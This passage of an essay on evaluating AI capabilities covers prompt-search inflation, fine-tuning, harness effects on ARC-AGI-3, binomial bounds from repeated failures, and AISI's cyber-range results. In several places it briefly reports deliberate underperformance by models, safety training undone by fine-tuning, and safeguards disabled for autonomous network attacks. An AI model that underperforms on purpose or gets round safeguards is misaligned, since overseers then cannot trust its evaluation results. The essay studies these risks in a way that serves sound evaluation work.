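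The same change lets us examine prompt E. Its method gives 40 + 8 = 48 for 200!, but the correct answer is 49, because 125 is 5 × 5 × 5 and contributes a third factor of 5. A model that answers 48 is following the instructions, while one that answers 49 understands something that isn't in the prompt.

None of these rules gives a natural boundary, and the evaluator may not need one. Success with prompt E is good evidence that a model can carry out a method, but not that it can find one. Reporting the success rate for each prompt from A to F shows how much help the model needs. On a dispositional account, evaluators should report this kind of curve, here with the amount of help as the condition that varies.

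### The luck of the best prompt

Searching for a good prompt inflates scores even when no prompt contains any part of an answer. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 test items, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every prompt. By chance, some prompts will score above 50% and some below. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best-scoring prompt will score about 59%, although it is no better than the others.

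| Prompts tried | Expected best score with 100 items | Expected best score with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

These figures assume that the model has a 50% chance of solving each item. If it always solves half the items and never solves the rest, every prompt scores exactly 50%, so choosing the best prompt doesn't raise the score. If the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 20 prompts scores about 58% on 100 items.

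A held-out test set corrects the inflation. The evaluator picks the winning prompt on the first 100 items, then runs it on 100 new ones. The new items played no part in the choice, so the expected score is 50%, with the usual standard error of 5 points. She can use this correction only once, because if she also tries the runner-up on the new items, the better of the two scores will be about 53% on average.

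The held-out score is a fair estimate for the selected prompt, but a better prompt may have been passed over. Suppose 19 prompts have a true accuracy of 50% and one has 60%. By chance, the best score among the 19 will be about 59% on 100 development items, so the better prompt is selected only a little more than half the time. The held-out score will then average about 56%, although the model gets 60% with the better prompt. Trying more prompts wouldn't help much, but with 1,000 development items the better prompt would almost always be selected.

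Choosing a separate prompt for each item inflates the score much more than choosing one for the whole test. If each of 20 prompts has an independent 50% chance of success on an item, all 20 will fail on only about one item in a million. An evaluator who counts an item as solved if any prompt solved it is calculating pass@20, with prompts in place of attempts.

Some tests in 2026 include a separate practice stage. According to Laurente-Ticong, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave each model in its simulated robot benchmark five practice runs per task to develop strategies and save instructions for itself. The scored runs then used scenes with different layouts and lighting. The model thus does part of its own elicitation, and its saved instructions help only if they also work in the new scenes.

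A score can fall on held-out tasks even if the evaluator didn't select a lucky setup. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports that his software for solving an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on a held-out one. He suggests that some of the gap is an ordinary loss on new tasks. But the held-out run also used a privacy setting that switched off tools, and it ran while OpenAI's service was unstable.

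The two sets may also differ in difficulty. The *ARC-AGI-3* launch paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder than the semi-private set, the hidden games on which it tests commercial models. Until that is settled, the gap between a model's scores on the two sets is weak evidence about overfitting (fitting a setup to particular test items).

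Readers can't correct for a search they don't know about. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. For example, the ExploitBench score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, so it may show that good conditions exist, but customers can't use them.

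The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI sees less cause for suspicion, since setups and grading routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He proposes that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure. They would also need to state how many setups they tried, because the expected inflation in the score depends on that number.

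### Fine-tuning as evidence

Instead of searching for a better prompt, an evaluator can fine-tune the model on examples of the task. If the model then succeeds, the training may have revealed an existing ability or created a new one. Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a new model, because it doesn't differ in kind from any other training. Strictly speaking, the success belongs to the new model, but they accept it as indirect evidence about the original. If the fine-tuning needed very little compute compared with the original training, the original model probably had the ability already. They suggest that the amount of compute could measure how hard an ability is to elicit, but leave the idea to future work.

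The proposal replaces a yes-or-no question with a quantity that evaluators can measure, and it gives sensible results in clear cases. For example, a little further training can undo safety training, so safety training seems to leave abilities in place. METR likewise counts refusals as spurious failures, partly because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. But several objections suggest that the amount of computing is a poor measure on its own.

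A model can learn some things from scratch with little training. A few examples may be enough to teach it an invented password, which it can't have known beforehand. The amount of computing also doesn't reflect what the examples contain. Training on fifty examples that only show the required format may take as much computing as training on fifty expert solutions, but the expert solutions could teach the model how to do the task. Distillation shows that this can happen, since the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

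The result also depends on what the fine-tuning computation is compared with. Suppose fine-tuning takes 10²⁰ calculations. That is 1% of the original training if the model needed 10²² calculations, but only 0.001% if it needed 10²⁵. The second model would seem closer to having the ability only because its original training took more calculations. A more efficient fine-tuning method would reduce the calculations needed for both, even though neither original model had changed.

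Controls can answer some of these objections. Suppose a model scores 10% on a chemistry test, 45% after training on 200 history questions in the same format, and 60% after training on 200 chemistry questions instead. The history questions can't have taught it much chemistry, so most of the rise to 45% probably reflects knowledge it already had. The other 15 points could reflect either prior knowledge or chemistry it learned from the examples. The evaluator could give the same chemistry training to a model that had never seen any chemistry. If that model also reached 60%, the examples would be supplying most of what the test requires. METR's rule against fine-tuning a model on solutions to the test tasks is a minimum, since training on similar tasks can teach the same skill.

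For some decisions, the cost of obtaining an ability matters more than its source. If a developer publishes a model and anyone can make it dangerous with $100 of fine-tuning, the danger is the same whether the fine-tuning revealed the ability or created it. The developer needs to know whether people could get the same ability as cheaply without this model.

### The same prompt or the best prompt

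Evaluators who compare two models have to decide whether to give both the same prompt. Suppose model A scores 70% with one prompt and 60% with another, while model B scores 55% and 75% with the same two prompts. A scores higher with the first prompt, but B scores higher with the second and also when each model gets its best prompt.

Giving every model the same prompt is simple, and outsiders can check it. Liang and colleagues did this in HELM, a large comparison of language models, and avoided what they called "model-specific incantations". They regard prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do with it. They also argue that the same conditions may hold some models back more than others. If Kevin is short-sighted and a colleague isn't, testing both without glasses will understate how well Kevin can detect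 forgeries. Harding and Sharadin would look for the best conditions for each model, and use their test of trying to exclude prompts that do the task for the model.

Testing each model with its best prompt has a practical weakness, because the evaluator may search harder for one model than for another. If two models both have a true accuracy of 50% with every prompt, a developer that tries 100 prompts on its own model and 5 on a rival's would expect best scores of 62.5% and 55.8% on 100 items. Scoring the chosen prompts on held-out items would remove this false lead of nearly seven points. A longer search would still give an advantage when some prompts really are better, so a fair comparison also requires equal effort. Equal effort is hard to define, because the developer knows its own model well and may find a good prompt for it on the first try.

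Self-reported scores seldom meet these conditions. When ARC Prize introduced its verified results, it said that such scores can't be compared like for like, citing differences in prompting methods and choice of test data.

The better method depends on the decision. A buyer who will write one prompt and send it to whichever model is cheapest that day should test all the models with that prompt. A buyer who will build a product around one model should compare the models at their best, within the time and money she would spend on the setup. A safety team needs the best setup for the model it is testing and may not need to compare models.

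### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The scores reflect efficiency as well as success, so a model that needs twice as many moves as a typical human tester on a level gets only a quarter of the credit for it.

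The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but the harness doesn't preserve its private reasoning. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model uses context-management features that its developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its private reasoning from one request to the next and replace old parts of a long conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

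| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure is the best of six scores, and ARC Prize's testing policy is to use single runs without averaging. Picking the best score makes little difference to the adapter result, since its six scores average 98.3%. At maximum effort, the gap between the two harnesses is 36 points, and the adapter run cost about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

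With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be chance, as each score comes from one run. Or a model with no private reasoning may put more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models because every company's model gets the same interface. The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game but lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions.

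The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives a further reason to avoid elaborate harnesses: a score should not measure the ingenuity of the harness's builders. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with one harness and 0% without it. On the game BP35, the model scored 0% either way. The improvement depended on the kind of game, so in METR's terms the harness had fixed a tradeoff.

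OpenAI had already argued for the other kind of harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products preserve that reasoning. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the same settings as its customers.

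François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. At the launch in March, ARC Prize planned to use no harness for official scores, but it now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

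Astra's 99.9% is a fair result by the rules for prompts discussed above. OpenAI's features contain no hints about the games, they work the same way for every task, and ARC Prize ran the test on unpublished games. The score is therefore strong evidence that Astra solves such games efficiently under some conditions, which is what the orthodox analysis requires. However, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it can't check what passes from one move to the next. The score of 62.7% measures a somewhat different ability, which is playing well when the model carries over only the thoughts it wrote down.

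Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol comes from the public games, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's 99.9% either.

A comparison of models at their best might also look different from the official ranking. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test and Astra scored 62.7%, but TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee a score of 100%, because extra moves lower the score, and the harness would break Chollet's rule if Nvidia built it for these games. Even so, the result suggests that much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the Standard harness depends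 on how well each model works with that harness.

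## What a success and a failure to find one each establish

If a search for the best setup produces even one genuine success, it proves that success is possible under those conditions. If every attempt fails, success may still be possible with more attempts or a different setup, so failures can't prove that it is impossible, however many there are.

This asymmetry depends on the kind of claim. One wrong sum refutes the claim that a model always adds correctly, but no number of right ones proves it. Claims about a success rate, which matter for the dispositional account, are symmetrical. Twelve failures in twelve attempts give an upper bound on the rate, just as twelve successes give a lower bound.

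The success also has to be genuine. Scoring software that occasionally accepts wrong answers will eventually pass even a useless model, so an evaluator who finds a single success should read it before reporting it. Software that rejects correct answers weakens the evidence from failures. If it misses half of the real successes, a run of recorded failures is compatible with a success rate about twice as high as if it missed none.

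### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts at a task under the same conditions, and all of them fail. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1% per attempt. For n failures in a row, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

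If the true success rate is at the 1% bound, somebody else who also makes 300 attempts has a 5% chance of failing every time, and so a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, an evaluator who stops after n failures can't rule out, at this level of confidence, that a user with n attempts would very probably succeed.

To conclude that a user's chance of success is below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many failed attempts as the user will make. The table shows both calculations.

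| Attempts the user can make | User's chance of at least one success, at the bound from 0 in 300 | Failed attempts needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 59 |
| 10 | 10% | about 580 |
| 30 | 26% | about 1,750 |
| 300 | 95% | about 17,500 |

The bound is the worst case the data leave open, and the true rate may well be zero. How likely a later success is depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. If she thought every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after 300 failures she should put the probability of at least one success in the next 300 attempts at about 50%. If she was 90% sure that the model could not do the task, and spread the other 10% evenly over all rates, the probability is about 1 in 5,400. The same 300 failures support both conclusions, so the reasons for thinking a task impossible matter as much as the number of failures.

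All of this applies only to the conditions the evaluator sampled. If she used one prompt 300 times, the bound covers only that prompt. If she used ten prompts 30 times each, she has good evidence about those ten but little about prompts in general. Even if 26% of the prompts in the population she drew from worked every time, she would have had a 5% chance of picking none of them.

If she instead draws 300 different prompts at random and tries each once, the 1% bound applies to the average success rate across all the prompts she could have drawn. That average could be 1% because every prompt works once in 100 attempts, or because one prompt in 100 always works. In the second case, a person who finds the working prompt can reuse it and share it, so the average is a poor guide to what determined users will achieve.

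### The 32-step network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In one range, The Last Ones, taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

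The intervals in the table come from applying the exact binomial method to these counts. The last two columns use the lower and upper limits of each interval, respectively.

| Version | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten new attempts, at the lower limit | Chance of ten successes in a row, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 50% | 1% |
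| May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 95% | 27% |

Both results prove that the model can complete the attack under AISI's conditions and make it unlikely that the successes were flukes. For someone who can retry ten times, the May result is strong evidence that at least one attempt will work. Neither result shows that the model succeeds more than half the time, let alone every time, since even the higher interval goes down to 26%.

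The two counts also don't show, by themselves, that the newer checkpoint is better. If both versions had the same success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. An improvement is more likely given that the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, Cooling Tower, which the April version had never completed. If the April version also made ten attempts there and the two had equal success rates, all three successes would go to the newer checkpoint by chance about 11% of the time.

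People who ignored the difference between checkpoints drew conflicting conclusions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some benchmark tests used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while others used a much stronger version. Harding and Sharadin's convention identifies a model partly by its parameters, so it treats these versions as different models despite their shared name. One version's success therefore doesn't prove that the other can do the task, nor is its failure evidence that the other can't.

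### What the failures in these tests meant

Claude Opus 4.6 made ten attempts at The Last Ones and finished none. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so this result alone can't distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model that finishes one attempt in four. The number of steps completed gives more information. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22, so the seven attempts Mythos Preview didn't finish must have averaged about 18.

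Partial progress can also help evaluators estimate success rates too low to observe directly. Suppose a task has three stages and the model gets through each one 10% of the time. It then completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 attempts will probably show no successes. If the evaluator instead starts the model at each stage 100 times, she should see about ten successes per stage and can multiply the three rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. This estimate will be too low if the model could have skipped a stage or taken a route she didn't think of, so a low estimate is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

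AISI ended each attempt at The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. An unfinished attempt therefore shows only that the model didn't finish within the budget. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this cap. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the cap, rather than a missing ability, caused its earlier failures on that task.

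A model can also fail before it reaches the part of the task that the evaluator wants to test. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment, but the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### A harder range in December

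What a success establishes also depends on the test conditions. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then built a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one fewer because an infrastructure problem cut a run short.

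By the same reasoning as for 300 failures, 12 successes in 12 attempts put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 78%. The bound for 11 of 11 is 76%, or 66% if we count the interrupted run as a failure. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Earlier models' failures on easier ranges would have been a poor guide to how long this range would go unsolved.

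Even a perfect record shows only what the models can do under the conditions of the test. Because of a configuration error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the runs don't show that they could have got in from the outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no person or AI system responded to the attacks as they happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

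These limits are no reason to think the models are weaker than they looked. AISI describes the results as minimum capabilities and expects that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. The tests don't show how much more the models could do in this network or how much less they would do in a defended one.

### When a finite test supports a wider claim

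Every evaluation tests some tasks and draws conclusions about others. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) define a capability relative to a family of tasks, such as all additions or all requests that a support desk receives, and work out what an evaluator can infer about the whole family from a limited number of tests. The answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance or correctness in every case.

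Averages are easy to estimate. If the evaluator draws about 400 tasks at random from the family, the model's score will be within 5 percentage points of its true average about 95% of the time. This holds however the model works, as long as the tasks she tests come from the same distribution as the tasks she makes claims about.

An evaluator can test each setting separately, but the number of tests then grows with the number of settings. When the settings overlap, she can use far fewer tests by reweighting one shared sample. Suppose two shops receive only refund and exchange requests. Refunds make up 80% of requests in shop A and 20% in shop B. The evaluator draws a sample that is half refunds and half exchanges. To estimate performance in shop A, she multiplies each refund result by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each exchange result by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, then averages them. For shop B she swaps the weights.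 If the model handles 90% of refunds and 50% of exchanges correctly, the estimates will be near 82% for A and 58% for B.

Weighting makes the estimates noisier, and the cost depends on how far each setting differs from the common sample. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski measure this with a quantity V, the χ²-radius, which is zero if all the settings are identical. Their method needs a number of samples proportional to

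(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where m is the number of settings, ε is the error the evaluator will accept, and δ is the probability that at least one estimate misses by more than ε. For the two shops V is 0.36, so the overlap term adds only about a third to the work. For m settings with no tasks in common, 1 + V equals m, and the shared sample saves nothing. And if a third shop also receives warranty claims, which the common sample never includes, no weighting can supply the missing results.

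Correct answers on a sample of cases don't establish that a model is correct in every case. There are 10¹² ordered pairs of whole numbers below a million. Suppose a model adds all of them correctly except for 1,000 pairs. An evaluator who tests a million pairs at random has only a 0.1% chance of hitting one of the errors. Her million correct answers can't distinguish this model from one that never fails, though they do support the claim that the model fails on fewer than about three pairs in a million.

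Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for Boolean circuits, which are simple networks of logical operations. An evaluator can't reliably estimate the number of errors a circuit makes, even if she chooses her questions cleverly and asks more of them than it would take to describe the circuit. A small circuit's errors can all fall within one short block of inputs that she is unlikely to test. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that real models' errors are concentrated like this. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for language models but haven't proved it.

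Tests can support a claim about every input if the evaluator already knows something about the mechanism. Suppose she knows that a model computes some parity function, which looks at certain positions in a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones there is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a model that computes the wrong one has only about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a large language model does arithmetic, let alone how it plans an attack, so testing alone cannot support claims that such a model never fails or can never do something.

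### Forecasting behaviour that no test has seen

Developers would like to know about rare harmful outputs before millions of people use a model, but a test of 1,000 queries can easily miss an output that will occur among 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful output on any one attempt, rather than only recording whether a single attempt did. If the harmful output is a specific text, an evaluator can calculate this chance from the probabilities of the text's tokens, even when it is far too low to observe by sampling.

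Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. In their experiments these top values followed a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, then −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in n halves the exponent:

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability, Q(n) | Source of the figure |
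|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful output. Yet the pattern suggests that among 100,000 queries, one will produce harmful output about once in ten attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models for dangerous information. They fitted the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a small set and compared the forecast with the result in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method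 underestimated the probability 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false reassurance.

A forecast of 1% that is accurate to within a factor of ten could still mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, and that users don't learn from their failures. These assumptions may be reasonable for ordinary use over a short period, but they are much less so for attackers, who change their approach when it fails and share what works. The method can therefore be used to extend a test to more queries of the same kind, but it can't be used to predict the results of new kinds.

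### Evaluators and the users they stand in for

A failure to find an ability is more informative when the people searching were good at it. Evaluators often employ a red team, a group who play the part of attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that if the red team is at least as skilled and as well staffed as the attackers it stands in for, its best result is an upper limit on theirs. The paper's example is 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the likely lone terrorists and are individually more skilled.

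If the red team fails 300 times, and each of its attempts is at least ten times as likely to succeed as a user's, the upper bound on a user's chance of success falls from 1% to 0.1% per attempt. A user who makes 300 attempts then has at most a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 95%. But nobody has measured the factor of ten, and the evaluator has to defend it with evidence about the skills, time and tools that the red team and users have.

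Such a limit also goes out of date, because new scaffolds and training methods let users achieve things that the red team could not. Redwood Research thinks a developer can deal with this by repeating the evaluation regularly, provided the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond. The problem is harder to handle with a published model, because the developer can't withdraw it and no red team can match everyone who might work on it in the following years.

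Concluding that a model is safe because it failed a test assumes more than skilled elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, name two other assumptions for existing models. The first is that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The second is that a model can do the dangerous task only if it can do the test tasks, since otherwise it might fail the test and still do the dangerous task another way. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

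They think it is easier to argue that elicitation was adequate for misuse than for harm a model might cause on its own. For misuse, the developer can give evaluators advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. For autonomous harm, there are no users to outperform, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that if a model underperforms on purpose, tests of its behaviour alone can't establish that it lacks an ability. A safety case that relies on such tests therefore depends on the assumption that the model cooperated.

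### Many cheap tries or one costly one

The number of attempts an evaluator should make depends on how many the user will have and how bad a failure would be. A mathematician looking for a proof can let a model try thousands of times while a proof checker discards the failures. For her, 300 failures are a weak reason to give up. A model that finds the proof once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row, but 3,000 attempts would give her a 95% chance of a proof.

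An engineer who wants a model to move a company's live database to a new system has one attempt, and a mistake could be expensive. A single success in testing is almost useless to her, and even 12 in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. She needs about 300 successes in a row to support a success rate of at least 99%, and the test databases would have to resemble the company's.

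An attacker who examines a copy of a program on her own computer can fail in private as often as she likes, but one who attacks a monitored network may get only one try, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The chance of at least one success in many attempts (pass@k) is the right measure for the first attacker, while the success rate of a single attempt matters more for the second. AISI's early ranges have no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts carry less risk there than they would on a monitored network.

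Long tasks make many attempts expensive for the evaluator as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Showing that a user with 300 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success would take 17,500 failed runs, at a cost of about $2.9 million. Evaluators who can afford only ten or twelve runs can establish that a model succeeds often, but not that it succeeds so rarely that a persistent user would probably fail.

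### From the model to the person using it

AISI tested what the models do on their own, not how much they would help a human attacker. A person working with a model could do better than the model alone, because she can steer it away from mistakes and supply knowledge it lacks. She could also do worse if she asks the wrong questions, fails to recognise a good answer or, in a physical task, lacks the manual skill to carry out correct instructions.

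Researchers can test this step directly by giving some people a model and others none. A randomised laboratory trial published in 2026 did so with 153 novices. Of the 77 who had a model, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who didn't (6.6%).

Nine completions are too few to show that the models were no help. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rate runs from about 10 percentage points lower with a model to about 7 points higher. Access to a model could have cut the rate to about a fifth of what it was without one, or nearly tripled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

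The trial is still better evidence about novices than any test of a model alone, because it includes the questions people asked and the mistakes they made in the lab. Its results make it unlikely that those models would greatly help people with so little experience. But the models dated from mid-2025, and the trial does not set an upper limit on what novices could do with later models, or on what trained biologists could have done with the same ones.

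## Where the comparison with human skill holds and fails

When a person succeeds at something hard, we usually infer that she could do it again and could do similar things. Few employers would ask one of the nine novices who completed the laboratory tasks to repeat them 300 times before believing that she could do such work. This inference relies on facts about people that may not be true of models.

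### What one hard sum reveals

In *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026) told 224 participants that a fictional person had solved, or failed to solve, one of 15 sums within 30 seconds, and asked which of the other 14 that person would solve. The participants then did the sums themselves, so the researchers could calculate how often people who solve one sum also solve another. The average predictions followed these true rates closely.

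The predictions fitted a model based on Bayes' rule, in which a success is stronger evidence of skill when fewer people would have achieved it. Suppose half of all people are good at arithmetic and half are weak. The good ones solve an easy sum 99% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while the weak ones solve the easy sum 90% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time.

| What we observe | Probability that the person is good at arithmetic |
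|---|---|
| Success on the easy sum | 52% |
| Failure on the easy sum | 9% |
| Success on the hard sum | 92% |
| Failure on the hard sum | 30% |

This calculation works because, among people, success on one sum goes with success on others. Someone who can add 100,034,090 and 1,023 in her head knows how to line up digits and carry, and she uses the same methods elsewhere. A model may have memorised the answer, or may use a method with different weak points. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mentions machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail to add seven ones. Models have improved a lot since then, but the order of tasks from easiest to hardest may still differ between models and people, so a four-hour time horizon on METR's scale doesn't show that a model can do everything that people who finish four-hour tasks can do.

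### Attempts that start afresh

People also make few attempts at a hard task, because they get tired and have other things to do. This makes a single success more informative. Suppose we know only that a person or model succeeded at least once, and we want to know whether the success rate is 1 in 2 or 1 in 1,000. With three attempts, at least one success is about 290 times as likely at the higher rate (87.5% against 0.3%). With 1,000 attempts, as a model might have, it is only 1.6 times as likely (almost 100% against 63%). Reporting the number of attempts and successes removes the problem.

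A person also changes as she tries. The table compares what we normally assume about her with two ways of running a model.

| Assumption about a person | Model whose attempts start afresh | Agent that keeps notes |
|---|---|---|
| She remembers her last attempt | False | True of whatever the notes record |
| Practice improves her results | False, since the success rate stays the same | Possible while the notes last |
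| Tiredness limits her attempts | False, and many attempts can run at once | False, but attempts that build on each other must run in order |
| After one success she can usually repeat it | True only if the success rate is high | Often true if the notes contain the solution |
| She can do similar tasks | Needs a separate test | Needs a separate test |

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, note that the harness around such an agent may also adapt its behaviour in response to feedback. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance on its first attempt, and what it records after each failure adds 10 percentage points to the next. It then has an 85% chance of succeeding within five attempts, compared with 41% for five fresh attempts at 10% each. The usual formula for pass@k doesn't apply to this agent, because its attempts aren't independent. To estimate its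 chance of success, the evaluator has to run the whole sequence of five many times, clearing the notes before each sequence.

If the notes contain the solution, the agent may succeed next time just by copying it. To test whether the agent has learned anything more general, an evaluator should keep the notes and change the task, as Artificial Analysis did when it altered the scenes after its robot practice runs.

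Deleting the notes returns the agent to 10%, so the improvement belongs to the model and its notes together. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues call such a combination an embedded system. Its human counterpart is a graduate with pencil and paper.

### What skill adds to ability

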